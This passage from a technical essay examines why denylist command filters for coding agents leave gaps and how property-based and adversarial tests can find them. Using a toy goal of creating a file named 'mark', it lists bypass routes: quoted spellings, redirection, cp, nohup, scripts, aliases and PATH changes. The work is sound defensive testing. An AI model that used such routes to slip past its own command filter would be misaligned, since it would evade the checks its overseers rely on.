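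Sabar mentions other settings that have the same effect, such as `shopt -s extglob`, which turns on additional wildcard notation in Bash, and `unset`, which removes definitions. He concludes that no parser can parse every Bash script correctly without also executing scripts. As a compromise, he suggests executing such settings when they appear at the top level of a script, where people usually put them.

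The risk that aliases pose to a command filter depends on how the surrounding software starts the shell. Under POSIX, a new shell does not inherit aliases from an earlier one. A coding agent that starts a new shell for every command therefore loses any alias that an earlier command defined, although each shell may start with aliases of its own. An agent that uses one shell for a whole session keeps its aliases, so if an earlier command made `ls` an alias for `touch`, `ls mark` will create a file named `mark`.

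### When the filter and the shell parse differently

A filter can misparse a command even when the text has one correct structure. It usually relies on a small custom parser or a borrowed one, and that parser may follow different rules from the shell that runs the command.

Brace expansion can make the same command do different things in different shells. The POSIX standard permits a shell to add one expansion of its own before all the others, and Bash uses this position for braces, according to GNU's *Shell Expansions*. Bash expands `touch {mark,note}` to `touch mark note`, which creates two files. A shell without brace expansion creates a single file named `{mark,note}`. A filter might refuse `touch` only when one of its arguments is exactly `mark`, and its parser might apply only the expansions that POSIX requires. That filter would find one argument, `{mark,note}`, and allow the command,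 and Bash would then create `mark`. The filter would not have this gap if the machine's shell did not expand braces.

The standard also makes `$((` ambiguous. It normally begins a calculation, but it can also begin a command substitution whose command starts with a parenthesis. A shell has to try reading the text as a calculation first, and treat it as a command substitution only if it can't be a calculation. A filter that skips everything starting with `$((`, on the assumption that arithmetic is harmless, will miss the command when the text is a command substitution.

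Using the shell's own parser removes many of these differences, but not all. Sabar built his tool on Bash's parser and still found a mismatch, caused by a bug in how Bash records one kind of `case` statement inside a command substitution. The parser also treats both `some_word` and `$var` simply as words, and Bash works out what they stand for later, in a function several thousand lines long. A filter can therefore use the parser's output to find where each word begins and ends, but not what Bash will replace it with.

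Parsing is still an improvement for some purposes. The original touch filter, the raw version, searches the whole text for "touch". The parsed version splits the text into commands, removes the quotation marks, and refuses any command named `touch`.

| Command | Leaves a file named `mark`? | Raw version | Parsed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `touch mark` | yes | rightly blocked | rightly blocked |
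| `echo touch` | no | needless block | rightly let through |
| `ls # touch` | no | needless block | rightly let through |
| `to"uch" mark` | yes | gap | rightly blocked |
| `nohup touch mark` | yes | rightly blocked | gap |
| `$t mark` | if `t` holds `touch` | let through | let through |
| `> mark` | yes | gap | gap |

The parsed version needlessly blocks fewer commands because it ignores "touch" in arguments, as in `echo touch`, and in comments, which start with `#` and are discarded by the shell. But it allows `nohup touch mark`, which the raw version blocks. The utility `nohup` keeps a program running after its user logs out, and it takes that program's name as an argument, so the parsed version sees `nohup` as the command name. Its author could add a rule for `nohup`, but would then need one for every other utility that starts a program named in its arguments.

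Refusing every command that either version refuses would close the gaps for `to"uch" mark` and `nohup touch mark`, but it would also bring back all the needless blocks of the raw version.

A parser is more useful for redirection. The standard gives two commands that differ only in the position of a backslash: `echo \2>a` writes the character 2 into a file named `a`, while `echo 2\>a` prints `2>a` on the screen and creates nothing. A rule that matches `>` in the raw text blocks both. A rule that checks the parsed command can block only real redirections to a file named `mark`, which would close the gap for `> mark` while blocking almost no normal work. It would still need to handle `> $n`, which creates `mark` whenever the variable `n` holds that name. Blocking every redirection to a variable would stop a good deal of normal work, because scripts often keep file names in variables.

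### Other programs that create the file

If the filter interprets every word of a command as the shell does, it can identify which program will start and with what arguments. But a list of forbidden programs is a poor way to describe a forbidden effect.

Utilities can often do more than the task they are known for. `touch` creates a file only as a side effect, and `cp note mark` creates a file called `mark` if a file named `note` exists. Editors, compilers and download tools also write files under names the user chooses. If all that matters is whether `mark` exists afterwards, these programs are equivalent, even though their manuals describe different tasks and the resulting files have different contents.

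Someone writing a denylist has to search for commands by effect, but manuals and menus are arranged by purpose. The search is also harder for a common effect, such as creating a file, than for a rare one, such as changing the machine's clock, because a large share of software creates files.

Some programs take their instructions from a file, as the shell does in `sh job`. A command can also be just `make`, which runs the instructions in a project's build file. Coding agents often edit files with a separate tool, so the command filter may never have checked the contents of the build file.

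The filter could open the build file and apply its rules there too, but it would then need a parser for build files as well as one for the shell, and would face the same parsing problem again. According to Oils, parsing GNU Make, like parsing C++ or Perl, can depend on running part of the program. The build file can also refer to other files, and any of them can change between the filter's check and when `make` reads them.

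A program's name is a weak guide to what it does. If someone has copied the `touch` program to a file called `stamp`, then `./stamp mark` runs the same instructions and creates `mark`. A project may also contain its own harmless script called `touch`. A filter could identify exact copies of a program by comparing the file's fingerprint with a stored one, but a program compiled from slightly different source code has a different fingerprint and may do the same thing.

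### What the machine supplies

When a command name contains no slash, the shell must determine what it refers to. Greenberg and Blatt count eleven points in the standard's procedure for doing this. The name may refer to a command built into the shell, a user-defined function, or a separate program, which the shell finds by searching the directories listed in the variable `PATH`, in order. So even `ls`, the harmless command in the running example, has no fixed meaning. If an earlier command in the same session defined a function named `ls` that contains `> mark`, typing `ls` creates the file `mark`. Changing `PATH` can also make the shell run a different program named `ls`.

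Other variables have less obvious effects. On systems that support `ENV`, an interactive shell starts by running the commands in the file that variable names, so starting a shell can create `mark`. `LC_COLLATE` affects which characters belong to a range such as `[a-m]`, and therefore which files a wildcard pattern matches. The working directory also matters, because `> mark` causes the forbidden effect only while the shell is in the scratch directory and creates a file somewhere else if the user has moved.

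A project's settings can also make an ordinary program start another one. GitLab (2026) reported in October that some of these settings are selected separately for each file, so blocking a fixed list of setting names cannot disable them all.

The software around the shell can reduce this dependence by starting every command in a new shell with a fixed `PATH`, known values for the other variables, and no leftover functions or aliases. It cannot reset files such as scripts, build files and project settings in the same way, because most commands are meant to leave changed files for later commands to use.

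The set of installed programs also changes over time. Suppose an administrator checks every program on the machine and writes a rule for each one that can create a file. A week later, a user installs a new editor. The set *E* of commands that create `mark` has grown but the set *D* of refused commands has not, so a denylist that was complete now has a gap. An update can also create a gap by adding an option to a program the administrator had already checked. Programmers install packages routinely, and coding agents may do so as part of their tasks.

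### A specification for every program

A proof that a denylist is complete must show that *e*(*c*, *s*) = 0 for every command *c* that the filter allows and every state *s* in which the filter has to work, where *e* is the function from the argument about host states. A model such as Smoosh can follow a command until the shell starts a separate program. From there, the proof needs a specification of the program that lists every change it may make, for any arguments and in any state. If the specification of a single permitted program omits one way of creating a file, the proof is unsound.

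Researchers have written partial specifications of commands by hand for other purposes, such as speeding up shell scripts and finding bugs in them, but the work is slow. In *Caruca*, Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025) needed more than 200 hours of expert work just to establish what types of argument 120 commands take.

The Caruca system produces command specifications automatically. A language model reads a command's manual and lists its options and the type of each argument. Ordinary software then generates many combinations of options, arguments and files, runs the command on each combination in an isolated copy of the file system, and records which files it read, created, changed or deleted. Caruca uses these records to infer when the command has each effect. For example, `rm` deletes an ordinary file but fails on a directory unless the user adds `-r`.

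The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of options. Caruca generates 8,749,056 test configurations for `rm` alone, though it uses at most four options at once and tries only the values −1, 0 and 1 for a whole number. The limit of four reflects how people write scripts. Of about 665,000 commands the researchers collected from public shell scripts, 64.7 per cent had no options and fewer than one in 10,000 had more than four.

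With this limit, Caruca takes at most an hour on 80 of the 120 commands and more than a day on 24. With a limit of two options, it takes at most an hour on 103 of them and more than a day on only one. Some of these times are projections from partial runs.

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's output with handwritten specifications for 60 commands and judged it correct for 59. The exception was `git`, which expects a kind of directory that Caruca doesn't create. They counted output as correct if it contained the information that existing optimisation and bug-finding tools need, which is less than a full account of a command's effects. They also found mistakes in some of the handwritten specifications.

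The researchers also report that Caruca's tests cover 97.78 per cent of the commands in their collection, but this figure depends on what counts as the same command. Only about 10 per cent of the collected commands matched a test exactly. Treating different file names and numbers of the same type as interchangeable raises the share to 18 per cent. Most of the remaining increase comes from treating any two pieces of text as interchangeable, which is reasonable for `echo` but not for a command whose behaviour depends on the text's content. When the researchers treated text as interchangeable only for commands that use it for printing or filtering, 236,048 of 666,468 commands matched, or about 35 per cent.

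Caruca's specifications are hard to use in a proof of completeness mainly because they describe the effects it has observed, while the proof needs a limit on possible effects. Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a version of `rm` that also writes a file called `deleted-5-files.txt` when it receives five file names. Caruca would miss this effect if it never tried five names. It also doesn't vary environment variables or include symbolic links, which are files that point to other files.

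Omissions that hardly matter for speeding up scripts can be important for a filter. The language model listed the options of 116 of the 120 commands without error. One of its mistakes was to leave out the `sort` option that names a program for compressing temporary files. Few people use this option, but it lets `sort` start another program.

A specification also applies only to the version of the program that Caruca tested. Common utilities differ between Linux, macOS and BSD, and some projects are rewriting them in newer programming languages. Caruca would have to be run again after each update, though this would take little human work. The output would still help someone writing a denylist, because observing a program create a file is firm evidence that the program needs a rule.

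For some programs, more testing would not help. `xargs` builds commands from its input and runs them, much as an interpreter does, and Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge that trying a sample of texts does not adequately cover it. A safe specification for such programs is easy to write: they may do anything the user has permission to do. A proof could rely on this specification only if the filter refuses these programs or limits them to a few fixed inputs.

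## How is a property-based test of a command filter built?

People who write a denylist rarely have a proof that it is complete, but they can look for gaps by running commands and checking what they leave behind. The simplest way is to use example-based tests, a fixed list of commands with the right verdict for each, such as "refuse `touch mark`" and "allow `ls`". Like the denylist, this list contains only what its author thought of, so someone who forgets that `>` can create a file will leave it out of both the rules and the tests. Property-based testing replaces the list with a general statement about all commands and a program that generates commands to check it.

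### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced property-based testing for Haskell, a functional programming language. The programmer writes a property, a statement that should be true for every input, as a short function that returns true or false. QuickCheck generates 100 random inputs by default and evaluates the property on each. If the result is false, it prints the input as a counterexample. In one demonstration, Claessen and Hughes deliberately misstated a law about reversing two joined lists, and QuickCheck refuted it on the first attempt with the lists `[2]` and `[-2,1]`.

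Many properties apply only to some inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the general form as

∀*x* ∈ *X*: *pre*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *f* is the program under test, *X* is the set of its possible inputs, *pre* is the condition an input must meet, and *P* is the property. A test checks this statement only on a sample from *X*. The part of the test that draws the sample is the generator, and the part that decides whether *P* holds is the oracle.

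Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, works in the same way and also draws 100 inputs by default. When an input fails, Hypothesis shrinks it by searching for a smaller input that still fails. Andy Gill, an early QuickCheck user, came up with this idea after finding some counterexamples too large to understand. He added a function that lists smaller values similar to the failing one, and made QuickCheck try those before reporting a counterexample.

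*Teralizer* (2025), a study of turning example tests into property tests, describes an absolute-value function that should return *x* unchanged when *x* ≥ 0 but mistakenly does so only when *x* = 0. The example test "the absolute value of 0 is 0" still passes, but a property test that tries several positive numbers fails because the function returns their negatives.

Examples also don't show what they are meant to test. Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* compares them to stories full of random details, with no clue as to which ones matter. If a test checks only that the filter refuses `touch mark`, the next programmer can't tell whether the reason is the program, the file name or the resulting file. Whoever writes a property has to state that reason.

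### Three properties of a filter

The first property is that the filter has no gaps. If a command creates `mark` in a fresh copy of the scratch directory, the filter must refuse it. With the earlier notation, where *e*(*c*, *s*) is 1 if command *c* creates the file in state *s* and *f*(*c*) is 1 if the filter refuses *c*, the property is

*e*(*c*, *s*<sub>0</sub>) = 1 ⇒ *f*(*c*) = 1

for every command *c*, where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the fresh state. A single counterexample is a confirmed gap.

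A filter that refuses every command has this property, so the test also needs to measure needless blocks. It measures them as a rate because a denylist's author may accept a few. The test counts the generated commands that leave no file named `mark` and calculates the share of them that the filter refuses.

The third property is that if the filter refuses a command, it must also refuse any rewriting of that command with the same meaning. Testers call this a metamorphic relation, which Naziri and colleagues define as one that relates the outputs of two calls whose inputs differ in a known way. Such a relation is useful when nobody can specify the right output. One of their tests checks that a language model's response doesn't depend on which other requests the server is handling, even though there is no single correct response.

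The relation lets a tester find a filter's errors without running anything. Quotation marks inside a word don't normally change which program the shell starts, so `touch mark` and `to"uch" mark` do the same thing. The touch filter refuses the first and allows the second, so one of the verdicts must be wrong. Here the error is allowing the second command, which is a gap. The verdicts also differ for `echo touch` and `echo to"uch"`, but there the error is the refusal. Running either command in a pair shows which kind of error the filter has made.

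The tester has to choose rewritings that preserve the command's meaning. Quoting a command's name stops the shell from replacing it with an alias, so the quoted and unquoted spellings can behave differently on a machine where `touch` is an alias. Both `touch mark` and `> mark` create an empty file if none exists, but if the file already has contents, `> mark` erases them and `touch mark` doesn't. The relation also can't detect a mistake that the filter makes on every spelling of a command, so a filter that allows every command satisfies it.

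### The worked test

The test needs a generator that produces commands that create the file. The following grammar describes this generator. Each line defines the name on its left, and bars separate alternatives, each of which the generator chooses with equal probability.

```
command  = step  |  step; command
step     = maker  |  harmless
maker    = simple  |  echo 'simple' > job; sh job
simple   = program name  |  > name  |  cp /dev/null name
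program  = touch  |  to"uch"
name     = mark  |  ma"rk"  |  ./mark
harmless = ls  |  pwd  |  echo touch  |  touch -c mark
```

The grammar covers four kinds of route: another spelling, a redirection, another program and a script file. The third form of `simple` copies `/dev/null`, a special file that is always empty, to the new name. The second form of `maker` writes a command into the file `job` and then runs it.

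The rule for `command` refers to itself, so the generator needs a limit on length. Claessen and Hughes describe a generator for branching trees that chooses a branch twice as often as a leaf, and so has only a 50 per cent chance of ever finishing. They gave each generator a size limit that starts small and grows during the test, and the loop below does the same.

```
function trial(c):
    box = new container with no network and an empty scratch directory
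    finished = run c in box, without the filter, for at most 5 seconds,
               waiting for every process that c starts
    found = the scratch directory contains a file named "mark"
    destroy box
    if found: return YES
    if not finished: return UNDECIDED
    return NO

function is_gap(c):
    return filter(c) = ALLOW and trial(c) = YES

function shrink(c):
    for each d in simpler(c):
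        if is_gap(d): return shrink(d)
    return c

for i = 1 to 1000:
    c = generate a command with at most 1 + i/250 steps
    count the pair (filter(c), trial(c))
    if is_gap(c): add shrink(c) to the set of gaps
    if filter(c) = REFUSE and filter(rewrite(c)) = ALLOW:
        add c to the list of mismatches
```

The test runs every command in a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and processes. This includes commands the filter refuses, to show what they would have done. Each command gets a new container, so a file left by one command cannot affect the next. The container has no network, so a generated command cannot download anything or contact another machine. The oracle, which is the line that sets `found`, inspects the directory from outside the container, so a command that redefines `ls` cannot hide the file.

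This test fails almost immediately with the original touch filter. Half of all single-step commands are makers, and five-sixths of the makers don't contain the word "touch", so 5 in 12 single-step commands are gaps. If we add a rule against `>`, the filter also blocks redirections and script files, and the share of gaps falls to 1 in 8. The remaining gaps are `cp` and the quoted spelling of `touch`.

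The rate of needless blocks is less informative here. Two of the four harmless commands contain "touch", so the measured rate for single-step harmless commands is about 50 per cent, but that figure depends as much on the grammar as on the filter. Adding the rule against `>` doesn't change the rate, because none of the four uses `>`, although the rule would refuse every command that saves its output to a file. To estimate how much a filter would disrupt real work, the tester should take harmless commands from sources such as logs from the same users or the commands that Lamprou and colleagues collected from public scripts.

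### Shrinking a gap

The function `simpler` lists the commands that are one step simpler than the one it receives. It first drops each step in turn, then replaces a script with the command inside it, and then replaces an unusual spelling with the plain one. Suppose the generator produces

`ls; echo '> ma"rk"' > job; sh job; pwd`

The touch filter allows this command, and it creates `mark`. Shrinking then proceeds as follows.

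| Command tried | Creates `mark`? | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `echo '> ma"rk"' > job; sh job; pwd` | yes | allows | keep |
| `pwd` | no | allows | discard |
| `echo '> ma"rk"' > job; sh job` | yes | allows | keep |
| `> ma"rk"` | yes | allows | keep |
| `> mark` | yes | allows | keep |

The test reports `> mark` because there is no simpler command left to try. The original command contained several possible causes of the failure, including the script file and the quotation marks. The shrunken command shows that neither is needed to produce it.

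Each candidate counts as a gap only if the filter allows it and running it creates the file. When the test shrinks `to"uch" mark`, it tries `touch mark`, which creates the file, but the filter blocks it. The test therefore keeps the quotation marks in its report, because they got the command past the filter.

Over 1,000 runs, hundreds of failing commands shrink to three: `> mark`, `to"uch" mark` and `cp /dev/null mark`. When a command contains more than one gap, shrinking keeps only one of them. For example, `to"uch" mark; > mark` shrinks to `> mark`, and the test reports the quoting gap only because the generator also produces it separately. A shrunk command is smallest only in the sense that no simplification on the list preserves the gap, so a different list might lead to a different command.

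### Runs that test nothing

A command that doesn't create `mark` satisfies the no-gap property whatever the filter does, so the run is vacuous. With a poor generator, nearly every run is vacuous.

Random text is the extreme case because it almost never forms a command that creates the file. The shortest such command is `>mark`. There are 95 printable ASCII characters, so a random five-character string has a chance of 1 in 95<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 7.7 billion, of matching it. Longer strings do little better, since they must still contain something equally specific in a place where the shell will run it. A million such runs without a failure would almost certainly not have tested the filter on any command that creates the file.

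Claessen and Hughes met a milder form of this problem when they tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded those that weren't in order. Short lists are much more likely to be in order by chance, so in one run of 100 tests, 49 lists were empty, 32 had a single element, and only 19 were longer. In another run, QuickCheck found only 64 ordered lists before reaching its limit of 1,000 candidates. The remedy was a custom generator that produces only ordered lists. Generators derived automatically from a program's code have the same weakness because they cannot meet complicated conditions of this kind, and *MUTAGEN*, a later testing tool, addresses it.

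The grammar above is a custom generator for commands that create `mark`. The tester should still report how many of the generated commands created it by each route. Claessen and Hughes warn that a programmer who doesn't look at the distribution of the test data may get "a false sense of security" from many inadequate tests.

But building commands to cause the effect brings back part of the original problem, because the grammar contains only routes its author knows. It can combine them in ways nobody would write by hand, but it will never produce a command that uses an editor or compiler the author didn't include. One way to widen the grammar is to let `program` stand for any program installed on the machine and to try `mark` in various positions among its arguments. Most of these runs will be vacuous, but the few that aren't may use routes the author hadn't considered. This generator also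 doesn't use the filter's earlier verdicts, whereas an adversarial search uses them to choose what to try next.

Code coverage is a poor measure of a generator, because just two commands, `touch mark` and `ls`, execute every line of the touch filter. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, instead plants known faults in a program and counts how many the test finds. We can do the same with a denylist by deleting one rule from a copy and running the test again. If the test reports no new gap, either another rule covers the same commands or the generator cannot produce a command that only the deleted rule blocked.

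The test itself can also be wrong. Claessen and Hughes found that their errors were split about evenly between the generators, the properties and the programs under test. They thought the errors in properties were worth finding because they revealed misunderstandings of what the program should do. For example, `mkdir mark` creates a directory named `mark`, which Unix treats as a kind of file. Whoever writes the oracle has to decide whether the directory counts as a file under the rule, and may discover that whoever wrote the rule never considered it.

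### Timeouts, delays and missing surroundings

If a command is still running when the time limit expires and the file hasn't appeared, the oracle can't classify the command. Existing studies settle such cases by convention. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) counts a 15-second timeout as a detected bug, and *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a test still running after 30 seconds as failing. This is reasonable when the functions under test should finish quickly. But a slow command may be harmless or may be a gap in the filter, so the worked test records it as undecided. Running the undecided commands again with a longer limit will settle some of them, but because of the halting problem, no limit settles them all.

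Some commands finish before their effects appear. For example, `(sleep 60; > mark) &` starts a background process that creates the file `mark` after a minute, but the shell returns at once. A test that checked the directory then would record the command as harmless. The worked test waits for every process to finish, so it reaches the five-second limit and records the command as undecided.

Waiting doesn't help if the command passes the work to something outside its own processes, such as a scheduler that would create the file tomorrow. In a minimal container the scheduler probably isn't running, so the request fails and the test records no effect. Cutting off the network can also hide an effect, because a command that downloads and runs a script to create the file would work on a real machine but not in the container. A tester can provide a harmless imitation of a missing service inside the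 container, but only if they know the commands might use that service.

The test also covers only one starting state, with an empty directory and fixed variables. The generator can vary the state along with the command, such as by putting random text in `job` or setting the variable `t` to `touch` in half the runs. The test can also submit several commands in sequence to the same container and apply the filter to each separately. This would find the case where one permitted command writes `> mark` into a file and a later permitted command runs that file.

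These difficulties would be worse for most other effects, since a file in a known directory is unusually easy to observe. Naziri and colleagues found that even a clearly documented property can be hard to check if the program doesn't expose the relevant behaviour. To show how cronie, a job scheduler, had read a line of its configuration, a test had to exceed one of the program's limits. Testing a filter meant to stop commands from reading a secret would require an oracle that can detect reads, which a directory listing doesn't show.

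### An oracle that repeats the filter's mistakes

Predicting a command's effect with the filter's own parser is faster than running thousands of containers, but it can miss bypasses caused by the parser's mistakes. Suppose the test uses the parser to check whether a command writes to a file named `mark`, and the parser doesn't expand braces, as in the earlier example of `touch {mark,note}`. The filter allows the command and the oracle classifies it as harmless, although running it in Bash creates `mark`. The test would pass however many commands of this form the generator produced.

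Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured the effect of this mistake in an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path an aircraft flies while it waits. Canedo changed a speed in the code from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24 per cent narrower. The test allowed a deviation of only 6 per cent but still passed, because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own function with the same wrong speed.

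Canedo then changed such tests to take their expected values from outside the code under test. In the part of the simulator that handles holding patterns, the share of 46 planted faults that the tests detected rose from 26 to 46 per cent, with no new checks. The reverse change, which made a sound test elsewhere depend on the code under test, lost 4 of 19 detections. All of the measurements come from one system and one author, who wrote both the simulator's tests and the paper. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the sample, because if a fault changes the result and the expected value by the same amount, comparing them can't reveal it.

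The oracle in the worked test avoids this dependence because the file system is separate from the filter. But Canedo also found that the dependence can enter through the generator. If the tester builds commands with the filter's parsing library, the generator will produce only commands that the library can represent, and may never produce the ones the library parses incorrectly.

### How well the method finds faults

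None of the recent comparisons of property tests with example tests involved a command filter. Most used mutation testing, in which researchers make many slightly altered copies of a program, called mutants, and count how many cause a test to fail.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and ran mutation tests on 40 projects. The average property test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average example test, but the example tests found more in total. According to Canedo, who discusses the same data, example tests caught 1,365 of the 1,610 detected mutants, and property tests caught 467, including 245 that the example tests missed. This is a good reason to use both.

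Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of random inputs. Of the mutants that property tests found at all, 76 per cent were found within the first 20 inputs and, by Canedo's account, 96 per cent within 350. A short test therefore finds most of what a given generator can find. The figures exclude mutants that the generator could never reach. For a denylist, those correspond to the routes missing from the grammar, which more runs won't find.

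Property tests did less well with Canedo's simulator. Of 366 mutants, they caught only 3 that the handwritten examples missed, while the examples caught 64 that the property tests missed. Per test, however, the property tests were 6 to 33 times as efficient as the examples.

Converting existing examples into property tests adds little if the examples are already good. *Teralizer* (2026) describes a tool that does this automatically for Java. Developers' own tests already detected 80.35 per cent of the mutants, and the tool raised that by between 0.05 and 0.07 percentage points. The new tests vary the inputs but follow the same paths through the program as the originals. For the touch filter, this would be like varying the file name in `touch mark`, which would never produce `> mark`.

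Language models now write many tests, so it matters whether they can write good properties. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. Each model received the documentation and had an hour per problem. With one prompt, the models could choose how to test, and all of them wrote example tests. The other prompt required Hypothesis tests that covered the documented behaviour. A bug counted as found if a test failed with the bug present and passed without it. The table shows the share of bugs found by five of the nine models.

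| Model | Free choice (example tests) | Property tests | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

The method explains only part of the large gain for Opus 4.8. When it was free to choose, the model usually stopped after exposing one bug and wrote a median of two tests per problem. A shorter prompt that asked for Hypothesis tests and full coverage of the documentation, without explaining which kinds of property to look for, produced almost all of the gain. Jing and colleagues think the request for full coverage was probably the cause, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of using Hypothesis. They also chose only bugs that a property test could find.

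The failures are more useful to someone testing a filter. In a sample of failed example tests, 59 per cent had a wrong expected value and 32 per cent tried only a few inputs, none of which triggered the bug. Most failed property tests had generators that avoided the bug. In 31 per cent, the model had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have exposed it, and in another 31 per cent the range of values was too narrow. Someone testing a filter makes the same mistake of discarding useful inputs if they leave out commands that the filter's parser rejects as malformed, since these may be the commands that the shell reads differently from the parser.

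In a study by Tanaka and colleagues, a language model wrote property tests and example tests for 16 short programming tasks with known faults. Each kind of test exposed the fault in 11 tasks, and together they exposed 13. In one task, the property tests missed a fault that appeared only for zero and negative numbers because the model had limited the generator to numbers from 1 upwards, while the example tests included 0, −1 and −7. In another, the example tests stopped at 35 and missed a timeout that the property tests found by going up to 100. Sixteen tasks are too few to rank the methods, but the results suggest adding known awkward commands to a filter's test as fixed examples, so that finding them doesn't depend on chance.

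Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, also used the method to look for faults that nobody had planted. They built an agent that reads Python code, writes Hypothesis tests and reports the failures it considers real. On manual review, 56 per cent of the reports were valid, as were 86 per cent of the 21 that scored highest on a rubric.

Naziri and colleagues extended this agent to programs that take text in a language of their own, such as compilers and databases. Of these studies, this is the closest to a command filter. One of the agent's tests generated schedule lines for `cronnext`, the part of cronie that lists when a job is due to run. The test compared the output with that of a separate 92-line model of the manual, which the agent had also written. For one schedule, `cronnext` listed a time on a day that the manual excludes. Naziri and colleagues filed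 180 bug reports across ten programs. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a reply.

False alarms were common. The researchers checked 30 randomly chosen failing cases from the agent and judged only 9 to be real faults. Many of the difficulties came from working out what behavior a manual specifies. A tester who has stated the forbidden effect precisely has less of this work to do, because they can check whether a file named `mark` is in the directory.

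## What do adversarial tests add?

The worked test draws every command from the same grammar with the same probabilities, regardless of how the filter handled earlier ones. An adversarial test uses each result to choose the next command. It aims to find one command that gets through, however rarely the generator would produce it, while random testing estimates how often the filter fails on the generator's output.

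### What feedback is worth

Suppose gaps make up one in a million of the generator's output. The chance that *N* random runs include at least one gap is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>

For 10,000 runs this is about 1 per cent. An even chance of finding a gap takes about 693,000 runs.

Now suppose that a command has three parts with 100 options each, and that only one of the million combinations is a gap. If each run shows which parts are right, a search can solve one part at a time and find the gap in at most 300 runs. But if each run shows only whether the whole command is a gap, a command with two right parts looks the same as one with none. Trying 10,000 different combinations has a 1 per cent chance of finding the gap, as before.

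Real searches fall between these extremes. A tester looking for ways to create a file named `mark` can record whether the filter allowed each command and whether the command created any file. An allowed command that creates a file named `note` is promising because the tester may only need to change the name. But it may be a dead end if the program always chooses the name itself.

### What to fix before the search

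The result of an adversarial test depends on what the tester could do, so four assumptions need fixing in advance.

The strength of evidence from an adversarial test depends partly on whether the tester knows the rules. If an adversary could read the denylist in a public repository, the tester should have it too. A tester who sees only the filter's verdicts will usually need more attempts to find a bypass, so finding none is weaker evidence of the denylist's coverage.

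The number of attempts also needs a limit, preferably with filter checks and container runs counted separately. If the filter checks a command in a millisecond and a container run takes a second, 10,000 checks take ten seconds and 10,000 runs take nearly three hours. A real attacker may have only a few attempts before someone notices, but can practise on a private copy of the filter, so the limit should reflect what the attacker can do in private.

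Testers must also decide which parts of the host state they may change. For example, `sh job` is a gap only if the file `job` contains instructions the denylist is meant to block, so the result can depend on whether an earlier command may write that file.

Finally, they must define success. For the touch filter, a complete set of assumptions might be that the tester knows the rules, may try 10,000 sequences of up to three commands, and may create files but not install programs. The tester succeeds if the filter allows every command in a sequence and `mark` exists at the end.

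### Coverage-guided and evolutionary search

A coverage-guided search records which branches of a program's code each input reaches. It keeps inputs that reach new branches and makes small random changes to them. The search is of little use on the touch filter, which has almost no branches, but it can explore the parser of a more elaborate filter.

Felici, Pozzi and Furia (2024) compared AFL++, a widely used tool of this kind, with ShellFuzzer, their own generator of shell scripts. They tested mksh, the default shell on Android, and gave each tool three 12-hour runs. AFL++ reached more of the shell's branches, up to 44 per cent against ShellFuzzer's 38 per cent, but found only four confirmed bugs to ShellFuzzer's seven. AFL++'s random changes can make a script invalid, so the researchers could not tell whether the shell should accept it and checked only for memory errors. ShellFuzzer's scripts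 were valid or invalid by design, which allowed it to expose five logic errors as well as two memory errors.

Two of the three AFL++ configurations also generated scripts that wrecked the test environment, up to eight times in a single run. Running each command in a new container, as the worked test does, limits this damage.

An evolutionary search scores each input in a population, then changes and combines the best ones to produce the next generation. Suppose the touch filter has a second rule against `>`, and the tester can see how many rules each command matches. The search might proceed as follows.

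| Command | Creates `mark`? | Rules matched |
|---|---|---|
| `touch mark > log` | yes | 2 |
| `touch mark` | yes | 1 |
| `to"uch" mark` | yes | 0 |

The count falls at each step, so the search can use it to keep the second command as an improvement on the first. The verdicts alone would rank the two equally, because the filter refuses both.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly on web application firewalls, which check requests to a website against rules and block suspected attacks. One such attack is SQL injection, in which a visitor's input contains instructions for the site's database. *A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls* (Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues) combines evolutionary search with machine learning to find SQL injections that a firewall misses. *DaNuoYi* (Li, Yang and Visser, 2022) trains a classifier on the firewall's earlier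 decisions to estimate how likely a new input is to get through. This estimate gives the search a graded score even though the firewall only passes or blocks each input.

DaNuoYi covers six types of injection, including shell command injection, and translates promising inputs from one type into another. On three open-source firewalls, it produced up to 5.78 times as many inputs that got through as the grammar did alone, and up to 3.8 times as many as versions that handled one type at a time. Li and colleagues counted any input that got through as a success, without running it to see whether it still worked as an attack. Many of the inputs may also share a cause, just as hundreds of failing commands in the worked test shrank to three. A tester of a command filter should therefore run each command and count the gaps after shrinking.

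Later firewall studies have tried other kinds of adaptive search. *RAT* (2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *AdvSQLi* (2024) generates attacks against firewalls that companies run as a service.

### Learning a model of the filter

A tester who cannot see the rules can try to reconstruct them from the filter's verdicts. A denylist of wildcards or basic regular expressions is equivalent to a finite automaton, which reads text one character at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. The state it ends in determines the verdict. The touch filter has six states, one for each number of letters of "touch" matched so far, from zero to five.

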